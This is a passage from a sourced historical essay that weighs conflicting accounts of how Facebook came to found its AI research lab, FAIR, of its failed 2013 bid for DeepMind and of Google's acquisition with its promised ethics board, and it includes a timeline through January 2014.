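He also mentioned Mobile Technologies, a speech-recognition and translation company that Facebook had agreed to buy in August. The Pittsburgh company made Jibbigo, an app that translated speech in one language into speech in another, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Facebook is snapping up a speech-translation company* (2013). Tom Stocky, a Facebook product manager, called the purchase an investment in Facebook's long-term product plans. He said voice was becoming a more important way to navigate phones and the web, Tom's Guide reported. Zuckerberg told investors that the purchase would take Facebook's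 work "beyond just photo recognition to voice".

Facebook had reasons to want deep learning that did not depend on DeepMind. By October 2013, almost half of its advertising revenue came from phones, and Microsoft had shown what the technology could do for speech and translation a year earlier, in Rashid's talk in Tianjin.

Zuckerberg's phrase about world-class research sounds more like a description of a laboratory than of eight people improving the news feed, so he was probably already planning something bigger. If so, the call is weaker evidence of what Facebook would have done with the small group alone.

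### Public reasons and private talks

Reporters at the time thought Facebook was following larger competitors. MIT Technology Review wrote in September that Facebook was following Google and Microsoft, and it also mentioned Baidu's new lab in Silicon Valley, but not DeepMind. In December, Neal called Facebook late to the race and pointed to Google's lead, citing Google Brain and the hiring of Hinton. These reports show that the wider competition was a plausible explanation in 2013, before anyone had a reason to argue about FAIR's origins. They are weak evidence that DeepMind played no role, because Facebook would have kept any talks with DeepMind private.

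Facebook's own statements are similarly limited as evidence, because Zuckerberg would have said much the same whether or not DeepMind had prompted the AI Group. Companies rarely tell investors that they are copying a rival, and he would have talked about search, photos and voice whatever had first interested him in AI.

The group's work is better evidence than the statements, because it cost money and produced results that others could check. Facebook put its first deep-learning researchers to work on faces and photographs, of which it had enormous numbers. One of them came from a face-recognition company it had bought in 2012 and another from Google Brain. This is what one would expect from a company that wanted better products and had noticed Google's success. A company that admired DeepMind would more likely have started with general intelligence, though it might still have chosen some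 useful projects first.

Later accounts differ on how much Facebook wanted a lab. On FAIR's tenth anniversary, Meta presented the lab as something Zuckerberg had decided on very early. Schroepfer told Kahn that the company had been reluctant and that he had pushed for it. His account is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company. Kahn also reported that FAIR became much more urgent to Facebook once the company needed software to find hate speech and disinformation. Facebook began to tackle those problems in earnest only after the 2016 election, so they can't have been a reason for the decision in 2013.

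On this evidence, Facebook would very probably have adopted deep learning in some form without DeepMind. It had the data and the money, and its competitors had shown that the method worked. It is much less clear that eight people working on photos and the news feed would have grown into a laboratory with ten-year projects and a famous scientist in charge.

By the end of 2012, Facebook had ranked posts with machine learning and bought Face.com, but neither clearly involved deep learning. The AI Group, Ranzato's hiring and PANDA all date from 2013, and nobody has given a date for the engineers' first experiments with convolutional networks. Some accounts date Facebook's interest in buying DeepMind to as early as late 2012, though others disagree. If the early date is right, Facebook may have been considering DeepMind before it had its own deep-learning team.

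## Facebook's attempt to buy DeepMind

Zuckerberg has confirmed that Facebook tried to buy DeepMind. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO* (2024) quotes him telling South Park Commons, a San Francisco technology community, "I did want to buy DeepMind, but they went to Google." Accounts conflict on almost everything else about the bid, including when Facebook became interested, how much it offered and why Hassabis turned it down.

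### How the bid unfolded

Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography of him, gives the most detailed sequence of events. In his account, Google's Larry Page approached Hassabis first, in June 2013. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Page may have become interested because Musk had bragged to him about investing in DeepMind. Metz and colleagues reported that Page wanted to buy the company after seeing its software play old Atari video games.

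The software learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gets a numerical reward, such as +1, when the result is good. Over hundreds of games, it comes to favour the actions that earn rewards. One of the games was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After about two hours of training, the program could aim the ball to break through several layers of bricks, according to *Supremacy*, a journalist's history of DeepMind and OpenAI (Olson, 2025).

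Mallaby dates Facebook's talks with DeepMind to that autumn. Suleyman dealt with Amin Zoufonoun, who ran acquisitions at Facebook. Facebook offered a low price for DeepMind's shares and large signing bonuses. Hassabis then went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house, came away unconvinced that Zuckerberg understood how important AI was, and chose Google.

Google examined DeepMind before buying it. In his book *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz, one of the New York Times reporters, describes how Google's head of engineering, Alan Eustace, took Hinton to London on a chartered jet. Hinton lay down for the journey because a back condition prevented him from sitting. The sale became public on 26 January 2014.

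Olson puts the offers in a different order, with Facebook first. DeepMind was short of money and had tried unlikely ways to earn it, including a website that gave fashion advice. It had almost finished an iPhone game about astronauts racing to the Moon when Facebook's offer arrived. After Hassabis turned Facebook down, Musk offered to buy the company with Tesla shares. The founders refused because they did not want the shares and did not trust Musk to control AGI. In her version, Hassabis did not get Page's email inviting him to meet until after this.

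Zuckerberg's recollection fits Mallaby's order better. He said in 2024 that Hassabis had raised the price by skilfully "playing me off of Google", and that he respected Hassabis for it. This suggests that both companies were bidding at the same time. Olson's order is still possible, because Hassabis could have used a refused offer to bargain with the next buyer, and Olson wrote that Page knew about Facebook's offer when he negotiated. But if Page had been interested since June, Facebook may have been competing for a company whose chief executive already preferred another buyer.

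### What Facebook wanted

According to Olson, Facebook's interest was commercial. Zuckerberg was expanding by buying other companies. Nearly all of Facebook's revenue came from advertising, so he wanted people to spend more time on the site, and DeepMind's researchers could help Facebook choose the photos, posts and videos that would keep them there. Schroepfer described a similar purpose for Facebook's own deep-learning team in September 2013.

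DeepMind employed an unusual number of the people Facebook needed. Legg told Olson that quite a lot of the field's few dozen specialists had joined DeepMind. Its researchers got unexpected calls from well-known people in the industry who offered to triple their pay. A former employee told Olson that Zuckerberg was one of the callers. Another said that DeepMind had to sell because rivals would otherwise have torn it to pieces.

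Facebook could have wanted DeepMind without caring about AGI, because an established team of deep-learning researchers would have been attractive in 2013 whatever its founders hoped to build. Olson wrote that Zuckerberg did not want to run a separate AI company with an ambitious mission and a lot of ethics rules. This is partly her interpretation, but it matches Hassabis's reported impression of Zuckerberg at dinner.

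Still, DeepMind's mission may have been part of the reason so many specialists worked there. Hassabis and Legg had hired them when few other companies wanted them, and given them a long-term research goal rather than a product to improve. Without DeepMind, Facebook would have had to recruit the same people one at a time from universities and companies such as Google.

### What Google agreed to

DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale, according to Metz and colleagues. No one could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI the company built.

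According to Olson, the board was Suleyman's idea. He had worked with non-profit organisations and did not think a large company's promise of good behaviour would be enough. An ordinary board represents shareholders' financial interests, and Suleyman wanted a second board to look after safety and ethics. Hassabis and Legg opposed this at first, but he persuaded them. London lawyers later drew up an agreement that put any AGI under the board's control, and Google accepted it after several months of tense negotiation.

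Olson credits Page's idealism for this. Page knew the agreement could make it harder for Google to profit from AGI, but he had wanted to build powerful AI since Google's earliest days, and Hassabis found they thought alike. Google could also leave DeepMind alone because Google Brain was already improving the company's advertising and other products.

There is good evidence from the time that Google promised a board. The Information, a technology news site, reported it on the day the sale became public, citing two people familiar with the deal. Neither company had announced it. Three years later, The Guardian wrote that senior people at DeepMind had since confirmed the board existed, but the company still refused to name its members or say whether it had officially met. Metz and colleagues later found that the board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in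 a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX.

The promise therefore protected DeepMind much less than the founders had presumably expected. But they couldn't have known that in 2013, so the board's later weakness doesn't show that they were insincere when they asked for it.

### The price

Google confirmed the purchase but never announced a price, so reporters relied on unnamed sources. The technology site Re/code, which broke the story, put the price at $400 million, a figure repeated in Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014). The news agency AFP gave a range of $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). A source told TechCrunch the price was more than $400 million, and The Information reported more than $500 million.

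The two ends of the range may come from a confusion of currencies. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014) originally gave the price as $400 million, or £242 million. Later that day the newspaper changed this to £400 million, or $650 million, and noted the correction. Someone close to a British company could easily have said "four hundred million" and meant pounds, although no one has shown that this explains the lower figure.

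The higher figure, $650 million, is more likely to be right. Metz and colleagues also reported it almost ten years later, and it is compatible with both "more than $400 million" and "more than $500 million". People can also count the price of a takeover differently, because some payments depend on employees staying for several years.

Re/code's sources described the purchase largely as a way to acquire talent. One said that DeepMind had at least 50 people and had raised more than $50 million, according to TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014). Google paid $650 million, or at most $13 million per person, slightly less than it had paid for each member of DNNresearch.

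Accounts differ on whether Facebook offered more than Google. Metz and colleagues wrote that Zuckerberg offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than Google did, and *Genius Makers* puts that payout at about twice Google's. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) also reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Zuckerberg. But analysts told the Financial Times in 2014 that Google had offered better terms, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg earned his doctorate.

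The low share price and large signing bonuses could explain this. All shareholders receive the share price, but a signing bonus goes only to someone who joins the buyer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the founders own 20 percent of the shares. If Google pays $650 million for all the shares, the founders receive $130 million and the other shareholders $520 million. If Facebook pays $400 million for the shares and $200 million in bonuses to the founders, the founders receive $280 million and the other shareholders $320 million. Facebook's total of $600 million would be lower than Google's, but its offer would be better for Hassabis and worse for Thiel, Musk and the other investors.

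Olson's figure does not fit this explanation. Relying on a person familiar with Facebook's offer, she put it at $800 million, not counting the bonuses that founders usually get for staying four or five years after a sale. If that person was right, Facebook outbid Google for the shares as well, and the investors also gave up money when DeepMind chose Google. Several accounts agree that Facebook offered the founders more, so that claim is fairly secure, but it is still unclear whether its whole offer was larger.

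### Why Hassabis refused

The Information reported in January 2014 that it was unclear why the talks with Facebook had collapsed. Explanations came later, mostly from DeepMind's side or from writers who had spoken to its founders.

Metz and colleagues write that the deal failed because Zuckerberg would not agree to the founders' conditions. Olson similarly writes that Hassabis told Zuckerberg he would sell only if a separate board had legal authority over any superintelligence DeepMind created, and that Zuckerberg refused. She mentions the military ban only in connection with Google. The ban may have mattered less to Facebook, which sold advertising and had no obvious military business.

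Both accounts are based on substantial reporting. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for their article, and Olson spoke to Hassabis and Legg. But the story flatters DeepMind's founders by portraying them as having given up a fortune for the sake of safety. It especially flatters Suleyman, because the board was his idea. The Information's early report makes it believable that the founders asked Facebook for a board, because they obtained one from Google within weeks or months, but it does not show that Zuckerberg's refusal was the deciding reason they turned Facebook down.

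Mallaby puts more weight on the dinner. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The story depends largely on the memory of Hassabis, who has worked for Google ever since and so has reasons to remember Page as the one who understood. Later events could also have influenced his memory by making it easy to recall Zuckerberg as too excited about virtual reality. In March 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the virtual-reality company Oculus for about $2 billion, and in 2021 it renamed itself after the metaverse, its plan for a virtual world.

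However, the Oculus purchase also supports the story. Two months after Google bought DeepMind, Zuckerberg agreed to pay about three times as much for Oculus, a virtual-reality company. He evidently thought virtual reality was at least as good an investment.

A third possible reason is that Facebook might have wanted many of DeepMind's researchers to move near its headquarters in California, whereas Page was happy for them to stay in London. This could well have mattered to Hassabis, who grew up in London and built the company there. But neither Olson nor Metz and colleagues give it as a reason the deal failed. Facebook also let LeCun stay in New York when it hired him that year, so it cannot have insisted that all its leading researchers live in California.

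Zuckerberg's remark about being played off against Google suggests a less high-minded explanation, that Hassabis may have wanted to sell to Google all along and kept Facebook interested to raise the price. The remark is valuable because Zuckerberg is the only principal on Facebook's side who has spoken about this publicly. But he has an interest in this account, since losing to a clever negotiator is more comfortable than losing because he refused to accept a safety board. Business Insider noted that he did not elaborate, and Meta did not respond to its questions.

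These explanations are compatible. A founder who wanted to keep control of his research would want a safety board the buyer couldn't overrule, an owner who shared his ambitions, and an office far from the buyer's product teams. Page offered all of this, while Zuckerberg apparently offered more money and less independence. Independence, including the safety board, was probably the deciding factor, but the participants' statements don't show how much the board mattered.

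If the talks failed because of the safety board, then concern about AI's dangers helped prevent Facebook from buying DeepMind, which left Facebook still needing a research team. People worried about AI would then have influenced FAIR's founding in a second way, besides any help they gave DeepMind at the start.

This influence is hard to trace to AI-risk circles, though. The clearest link is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and met him to question him about them. Olson wrote that Tallinn later heard Hassabis speak at an Oxford conference and became one of DeepMind's first investors, partly to keep an eye on what it was building. He pressed the company to hire people to work on safety. But Olson attributes the board to Suleyman, who cared more about AI's near-term effects on society than about extinction. She also wrote that Hassabis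 did not share the investors' fear of an apocalypse. A founder with no connection to Yudkowsky could have asked for the same board, or for independence.

### When Facebook's interest began

Metz and colleagues give the earliest date among the later accounts. Citing three people familiar with the matter, they wrote that Google and Facebook were "angling to acquire" DeepMind by the end of 2012. Mallaby puts Facebook's talks in autumn 2013, and The Information reported in January 2014 that Facebook and DeepMind had been in serious talks in late 2013.

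Some news reports from January 2014 seem to support the earlier date, but they add very little to the evidence. The Guardian, citing Forbes, wrote that Facebook had reportedly failed to buy DeepMind in December 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* also said that Facebook courted the company in 2012, but it quotes an expert from The Guardian's article and may have taken the date from there too. The Guardian's article gets other dates wrong, saying that DeepMind was two years old and that Hassabis founded it in 2012. Since writers often get the year wrong in January, Forbes's "December 2012" could be a slip for December 2013, which would match The Information's "late last year".

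The date in Metz and colleagues' article is harder to dismiss because it comes from three people rather than another news report. But they were recalling events from 11 years earlier. The article also places Hassabis's decision to sell after the DNNresearch auction in December 2012, which leaves only the last few weeks of the year for him to change his mind about independence and for both companies to begin pursuing him.

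Olson's account points to a date in between, since she puts Facebook's offer roughly a year after it acquired Instagram. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012 and completed the purchase that September, so her timing suggests an offer between spring and autumn 2013. She also says Facebook had already failed to buy DeepMind before Google began several months of negotiation, which would put the offer towards the beginning of that period, but "roughly a year" is too imprecise to settle the date.

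The Information's report deserves the most weight on the later stages of the talks, because several people familiar with the negotiations described them to the publication only weeks or months afterward. Some of these people may have wanted to publicize that Google had beaten Facebook, but that would have given them no reason to change the year. The report and Mallaby's account together make it very likely that Facebook made its serious bid in the second half of 2013.

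Facebook could still have shown some interest a year earlier. "Angling" might mean only a few phone calls or an expression of interest at a conference, and Mallaby's date for the talks does not rule that out. Zuckerberg could easily have heard about DeepMind from Thiel, its first major investor, who had also been Facebook's first outside investor and sat on Facebook's board. But no one has shown that Thiel told him about the company, and even if Thiel did, that would not show that Zuckerberg tried to buy it.

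### Why the start date matters

If Facebook was trying to buy DeepMind at the end of 2012, the attempt came about nine months before it formed the Facebook AI Group and hired Ranzato. DeepMind could then have helped persuade Facebook that it needed deep learning in the first place. The AI Group might have been Facebook's first attempt to build what it had failed to buy, and FAIR its second, larger attempt. Of the possible timelines, this one best supports the view that Facebook was reacting to DeepMind.

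An autumn 2013 start rules most of that out. The AI Group already existed in September, with Ranzato as a member, and Facebook's engineers had probably been working on PANDA for some time. Buying DeepMind, which had at least 50 people, would then have greatly enlarged an eight-person group that Facebook had already formed for other reasons.

Even with the later date, DeepMind came before FAIR. When Zuckerberg told investors on 30 October 2013 that Facebook wanted to do "world-class" AI research, he may have been hoping to own DeepMind within months. He could have learned from the negotiations how much a serious research team cost, how badly Google wanted one, and what leading researchers would ask for, such as freedom from product work. DeepMind might therefore have influenced FAIR's size and form without giving Facebook the idea of taking up deep learning.

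The later date also leaves very little time between the failed bid and the new lab. If the talks collapsed in the last weeks of 2013, Facebook must have been trying to recruit LeCun before it knew for certain that it had lost DeepMind. The lab would then look less like a substitute for DeepMind and more like a second part of the same effort to acquire researchers. If the talks collapsed in the summer, which Olson's order of events allows, Facebook could have turned to LeCun because it had failed to buy DeepMind.

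An early start would not prove that DeepMind was the cause either. Hinton's students had shown in October 2012 how well deep learning worked on photographs, and that result could have led Facebook to look at DeepMind and, separately, to start building its own team.

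## How LeCun was hired and the lab announced

LeCun turned Facebook down at first. Ball's interview with him for the NYU Center for Data Science, soon after his appointment, gives the fullest account of how the company persuaded him to join. After Facebook had asked LeCun and Bengio for advice about deep learning, LeCun talked to Schroepfer, and the company asked whether he would like to join. He answered that he was happy at New York University and saw himself as an academic in the long term. He also said that he could not do some of his work, such as robotics and computational neuroscience, in industry, and that he did not want to leave New York. Facebook asked him who else was good, and he gave some names.

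Zuckerberg then told LeCun over the phone that he wanted to create a research lab. LeCun repeated that he would not leave his university or New York. Later, on a trip to California, he visited Facebook and talked to Zuckerberg in person. LeCun told Ball that by then it was "pretty clear" that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced lab with "very, very ambitious goals". Facebook had also accepted that LeCun would stay in New York and keep a part-time post at the university.

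In this version, Facebook offered LeCun a job, and Zuckerberg raised the idea of a lab with him only after he refused. LeCun may have condensed several conversations into a simpler story. But if he had the order right, Facebook created the lab partly to persuade him to join. A professor of his standing was unlikely to give up his research to improve the news feed, and Facebook would have faced that problem whether or not DeepMind existed.

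LeCun later told the story a little differently. In 2015 he told Popular Science that Schroepfer and Zuckerberg had liked what he said to them and then tried to convince him to run the lab. He remembered Zuckerberg offering him "carte blanche" and saying he expected the best AI research lab in the world. According to TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), the two executives first identified AI as critical to Facebook's long-term future, then decided to create a lab, and then picked LeCun to lead it. That order makes Facebook's leaders look more far-sighted, and LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist when he gave the interview. What he told Ball, when the events were fresh, is probably closer to what happened.

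None of this explains why Facebook, which had wanted advice, came to want a lab. The week after the announcement, LeCun told The Daily Beast that Ranzato's quick results had impressed Zuckerberg. LeCun knew what Facebook's executives had told him, but he was not at the company when Zuckerberg decided. He had also been Ranzato's supervisor, which gave him a reason to credit Ranzato.

### The announcement at Lake Tahoe

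Facebook unveiled the lab on the evening of Sunday 8 December 2013 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference in Lake Tahoe, where Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook were all holding receptions. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at the University of Sheffield, recorded the speeches on his phone and described the evening the next day in a blog post, *Facebook Buys into Machine Learning* (Lawrence, 2013). His friend Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who worked at Facebook, presented the lab to a selected audience. Zuckerberg was there to endorse it, but he let Candela and LeCun take centre stage.

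Facebook asked the guests to say nothing until eight the next morning. It also asked Lawrence to leave out Zuckerberg's remarks so that attention would stay on LeCun. Lawrence agreed with the reason and removed them. That is a pity, since Zuckerberg may have told the audience why he wanted a lab.

LeCun posted the news on his Facebook page on Monday 9 December. Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced part of the post. LeCun wrote that the lab had the ambitious, long-term goal of "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence", and he ended with "And we are hiring!" AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reported that Facebook planned to build the team in New York, London and Menlo Park, California. Facebook had also hired Rob Fergus, a computer-vision researcher at New York University, and agreed on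 a partnership with the university. Daily Research News Online's *Facebook and NYU to Open Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2013) gave LeCun's starting date as 1 January.

The lab took the name FAIR a few months later. LeCun later recalled that when he arrived, the existing AI Group had about ten engineers and two scientists.

Zuckerberg stayed at the conference to recruit more people. Lawrence (2013), in *Facebook turns to machine learning*, found it remarkable that the head of one of the world's largest companies would come there to recruit. Braun (2013), another machine-learning researcher, was less surprised. On his blog that week, he called Zuckerberg's presence partly a "logical consequence" of industry's investment in the field. He mentioned the takeovers of deep-learning companies and a new machine-learning laboratory in Berlin under Ralf Herbrich of Amazon. Zalando, a Berlin fashion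 retailer, had hired almost a whole year's worth of new PhDs from Braun's own lab.

### A timeline from late 2012 to January 2014

LeCun gave no dates for his conversations with Facebook, so the table places them between events with known dates. It ends on the evening of 26 January 2014, when Efrati (2014) reported the sale for The Information in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. "Documented" means someone published or recorded the event at about the time it happened. "Recollection" means the entry depends on what people said afterwards, and "date inferred" means the date is an estimate.

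| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Facebook and Google are both interested in buying DeepMind | Recollection: three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues about 11 years later |
| December 2012 | Google wins the auction for DNNresearch | Documented: papers from the auction |
| 2013, month unknown | Facebook's leaders review what the company will need over the next 10 or 20 years | Recollection: Popular Science, 2015 |
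| Spring to autumn 2013 | Facebook makes DeepMind an offer, in Olson's order of events | Recollection, with a vague date |
| June 2013 | Page approaches Hassabis | Recollection: Mallaby |
| Probably by September 2013 | Facebook asks LeCun and Bengio for advice | Recollection: LeCun to Ball; date inferred |
| September 2013 | Facebook forms the AI Group and hires Ranzato | Documented |
| Autumn 2013 | Facebook and DeepMind hold serious talks | Unnamed sources in The Information, January 2014; Mallaby later gave the same season |
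| Autumn 2013 | Hassabis has dinner with Zuckerberg | Recollection: Mallaby |
| 30 October 2013 | Zuckerberg tells investors about "world-class" AI research | Documented: transcript of Facebook's earnings call |
| Probably October or November 2013 | Zuckerberg and LeCun discuss a lab, first by phone and then in California | Recollection: LeCun to Ball; date inferred |
| 8 December 2013 | Facebook presents the lab to invited guests | Documented: Lawrence's blog, the next day |
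| 9 December 2013 | Facebook and LeCun announce the lab publicly | Documented |
| 1 January 2014 | LeCun is due to start as director | Documented as a plan |
| 26 January 2014 | The sale of DeepMind to Google becomes public | Documented |

Facebook probably asked LeCun for advice before the AI Group existed. He said the company wanted to know how to get into deep learning, and it would have had little need to ask if it already employed Ranzato. LeCun did not tell Ball which names he had given Facebook, but Ranzato would have been an obvious choice.

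The talks about a lab are harder to date. If Ranzato's results persuaded Zuckerberg, as LeCun told The Daily Beast, then the phone call came after September. It must also have come some time before 8 December, because LeCun still had to travel to California, New York University had to agree to share him, and he had to give up the directorship of its Center for Data Science. The call most likely came in October or early November, but this depends on LeCun being right about Ranzato.

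### Whether Zuckerberg turned to LeCun after losing DeepMind

WIRED UK in 2018 and Mallaby in March 2026 both wrote that Zuckerberg turned to LeCun after failing to buy DeepMind. If they were right, Facebook's lab was to some extent a replacement for DeepMind.

WIRED UK can't be right that Google bought DeepMind before Facebook approached LeCun, because LeCun's appointment became public almost seven weeks before the purchase did. The writer may have confused the purchase with the failure of Facebook's bid, which could have happened earlier. Hassabis could have told Zuckerberg in the autumn that he preferred Google and then spent weeks settling terms.

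In Mallaby's version the bid failed before the sale, which avoids that problem but leaves very little time to hire LeCun. The hire involved a university as well as a company, so even a hurried negotiation would probably have taken a month, and the bid would have had to fail by early November. Mallaby dates the talks to autumn 2013, which is consistent with this. The Information's phrase, "late last year", sounds more like November or December, although a reporter writing in January could easily have meant October.

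If Olson's earlier date for the offer is right, Zuckerberg had months to think of an alternative, but that date is hard to reconcile with The Information's report of serious talks late in the year.

Mallaby himself says that Zuckerberg was already courting AI researchers when he lost DeepMind. Documents support this, showing that Facebook had announced the AI Group and hired Ranzato by September. Facebook had also begun to cultivate academics well before its earliest reported interest in DeepMind. Lawrence recalled that in July 2012 it flew researchers from around the world to Menlo Park for its first "Academic Summit". So the failed bid does not explain why Facebook went looking for researchers, unless the disputed date of late 2012 is right and the bid failed much earlier than most accounts suggest.

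Losing DeepMind could better explain why Facebook accepted LeCun's terms. He refused at least twice to leave New York or his university before the company agreed. In the same few months, Zuckerberg was losing, or was about to lose, an existing team of at least 50 people. That might have made a part-time director on the other side of the country look much more attractive. But nobody has reported that this was the reason, and employers often give way because a candidate they want keeps refusing.

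The dates of Hassabis's dinner at Zuckerberg's house and LeCun's visit to Facebook are missing, and finding them would help more than any further interview about motives. Both men presumably travelled to California for these meetings, so old calendars or airline bookings might still show which meeting came first. If LeCun's did, Facebook was planning its lab while it still hoped to own DeepMind.

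### Google's lead and Ranzato's results

Lawrence wrote the commentary in The Conversation that explained the lab as a response to Google's purchase of Hinton's company. He was well placed to hear what people at Facebook thought, because LeCun was a long-time friend, Candela had been his collaborator, and Lawrence had listened to Zuckerberg's speech at the reception.

But he presented this as his own conclusion and did not attribute it to anyone at Facebook. He may not have known that Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind. Google had won the auction a year earlier, so the explanation also has to account for the delay.

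Lawrence mentioned that Google was by then using the Toronto group's technology in Google+, the social network it had built to compete with Facebook. People could search their own photos there for bicycles, dogs, beaches, sunsets and thousands of other things. This makes the delay easier to understand, because a year after acquiring three researchers and their method in December 2012, Google had a feature that Facebook's users might reasonably have wanted.

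LeCun's explanation, that Ranzato's work persuaded Zuckerberg, also fits the dates, but barely. Ranzato worked at Google until September, and Zuckerberg was telling investors about world-class research by 30 October, so Ranzato would have had less than two months to produce the results. He could have done so, because Facebook was already trying deep learning on photographs, as Machine Learning Times noted when it republished a CNN report. It is at least as likely that Zuckerberg was considering a larger effort before he saw Ranzato's results, and that they gave him confidence in it.

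Reporters in December 2013 treated the AI Group and the lab as a single decision. Gigaom's *Facebook hires NYU deep learning expert to run its new AI lab* (2013) called Ranzato one of the lab's first hires, although he had joined three months before the lab became public. AFP wrote that Zuckerberg had spoken of the plans on the October call. On this reading, the lab had been growing since September, and the failed bid for DeepMind came partway through. However, the reporters had no inside knowledge of Facebook's planning, and LeCun insisted that a research lab was new for the company.

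All three explanations could be right, because they answer different questions. Lawrence explained why Facebook needed deep learning, and LeCun explained why Zuckerberg thought his company could do it well. Mallaby's explanation concerns the last stage, when Zuckerberg had to decide how much to offer one professor. Lawrence's has the best support from the dates, because Google's purchase came first and Facebook had a product at stake. DeepMind's part depends on when the collapse happened, which no one has established.

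### LeCun's silence about DeepMind

LeCun did not mention DeepMind when he explained the lab's origins to Ball or The Daily Beast. This omission is probably weak evidence against the replacement theory. He may not have known about the secret bid, and if he did, he would have had little reason to tell a reporter that his new employer had first tried to buy another lab.

LeCun's silence in 2020 is slightly more informative, because newspapers had by then reported the failed bid many times and he talked to TNW about DeepMind as a competitor. He still traced FAIR to Zuckerberg's and Schroepfer's belief that AI would be critical to Facebook. But he was a senior employee describing the founding of his own lab, and people in that position tend to leave out their employer's failures.

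He may have alluded to DeepMind's work in an early interview with Ball. He said that computers had used reinforcement learning to teach themselves backgammon and simple video games, and could play them as well as humans. The remark about video games fits DeepMind's Atari program, although he named neither the program nor the company. He said the same technique could choose which stories to show in the news feed, with a click on the "Like" button as the reward.

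### Where the lab's design came from

LeCun's terms and experience shaped much of FAIR's design. He wanted to stay in New York, so the lab had an office at 770 Broadway, up the street from his department. He kept his students and postdocs at the university and expected to do more basic and less applied work there. He told Ball that the location also helped with recruiting, because some Europeans would move to New York but not to California, and the city already had people with industrial research experience.

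LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988 and became head of a research department at AT&T in 1996, according to Meta's profile page *Yann LeCun*. Bell Labs was the telephone company's research arm and perhaps the most famous industrial laboratory of the twentieth century. His team there built a neural network that read handwritten cheques, and by the late 1990s it was reading about 20 percent of all cheques written in the United States, according to AFP. LeCun had therefore seen a company pay for research, wait for it to work and then use it widely.

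He had also seen how easily a company can disrupt a laboratory. In 1996, AT&T announced that it was spinning off Bell Labs and NCR, the subsidiary that made machines with his team's cheque-reading software. The Daily Beast reported that the team was celebrating the machines' launch that same day. LeCun stayed with AT&T's remaining research group until 2002.

When LeCun became a department head, his boss advised him never to compete with the people in his group and to hire only people smarter than himself. LeCun repeated this advice to Popular Science in 2015. By then he had brought in Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning who had worked with him at Bell Labs, as a consultant. Léon Bottou, who had been writing neural-network software with LeCun since 1987, had joined from Microsoft.

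LeCun believed such people needed an ambitious long-term goal and some freedom in how to pursue it. He told TNW that publishing mattered to them because a scientist's "currency" is intellectual impact on the community. He was not worried that competitors would copy FAIR's results, because Facebook could make money from an idea by putting it in front of its own users, and a rival could not easily do the same. He also thought being a few months ahead of Google mattered little when nobody yet had the science Facebook needed.

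This was unlike Hassabis's secluded elite team. LeCun told Popular Science that no one organisation, even a big company, could solve the problem alone, and he ridiculed the film plot in which an isolated man in Alaska builds a complete AI before anyone else comes close. As far as his interviews show, LeCun asked for an office near his university, not for an ethics board as DeepMind's founders had.

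Only the plan for a London team might suggest a link to DeepMind. On 9 December Facebook named London as one of the lab's three sites, though Lawrence wrote that week that the details were unclear. Facebook may have expected to have DeepMind's staff there if it was still bidding for the company when it drew up the plan, or hoped to hire some of them if it had already lost. Lawrence gave a more ordinary reason, that Facebook had spread the lab across several cities to make it easy for leading researchers to join. Facebook later chose Paris for its first European lab, and LeCun told TNW that London had been "a more difficult turf to enter".

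### The goal of human-level intelligence

FAIR did share DeepMind's explicit goal of human-like intelligence, which Kahn reported. As early as December 2013, Lawrence wrote that Facebook was aiming at "something that could compete with a human".

LeCun had this ambition long before DeepMind existed. He saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he was nine and thought it had probably changed his life. By the early 1980s he was convinced the future of AI lay in machines that could learn. He told Ball that he wanted to create intelligent machines and to understand human intelligence, and that nobody could do one without the other. He compared this to flight, where birds inspired the first aircraft but engineers came to understand aerodynamics by building planes.

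LeCun did not expect quick success. He said that human-level machines were "far away" and that AI researchers had repeatedly run into obstacles they had not seen coming. In the meantime, he expected many useful applications. He told The Daily Beast that the lab's work might help with advertisements and messaging in the short term and with analysing images, video and sound in the medium term. In the long term, he wanted software that understood users' interests and aspirations well enough to pick the right news for them.

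This gave Facebook a commercial reason to care about human-level intelligence. LeCun argued to Ball that to know what will interest someone, a program needs to understand that person much as a friend would. He imagined a "digital best friend" that would be each user's main point of contact with the digital world. An advertising company could want such a program even if it knew nothing about AGI. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* later called the lab Facebook's first significant investment in fundamental research, but the research stayed close to the company's main problem of deciding what to show people.

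Fear of AI played no visible part in the goal. When The Daily Beast's reporter raised the idea of robots as future overlords, LeCun played it down, saying that the neural networks of the time were tiny compared with any animal's brain. He was already unworried in the month Facebook announced his appointment, years before his better-known arguments on the subject, but he did not claim that a much stronger system would be safe.

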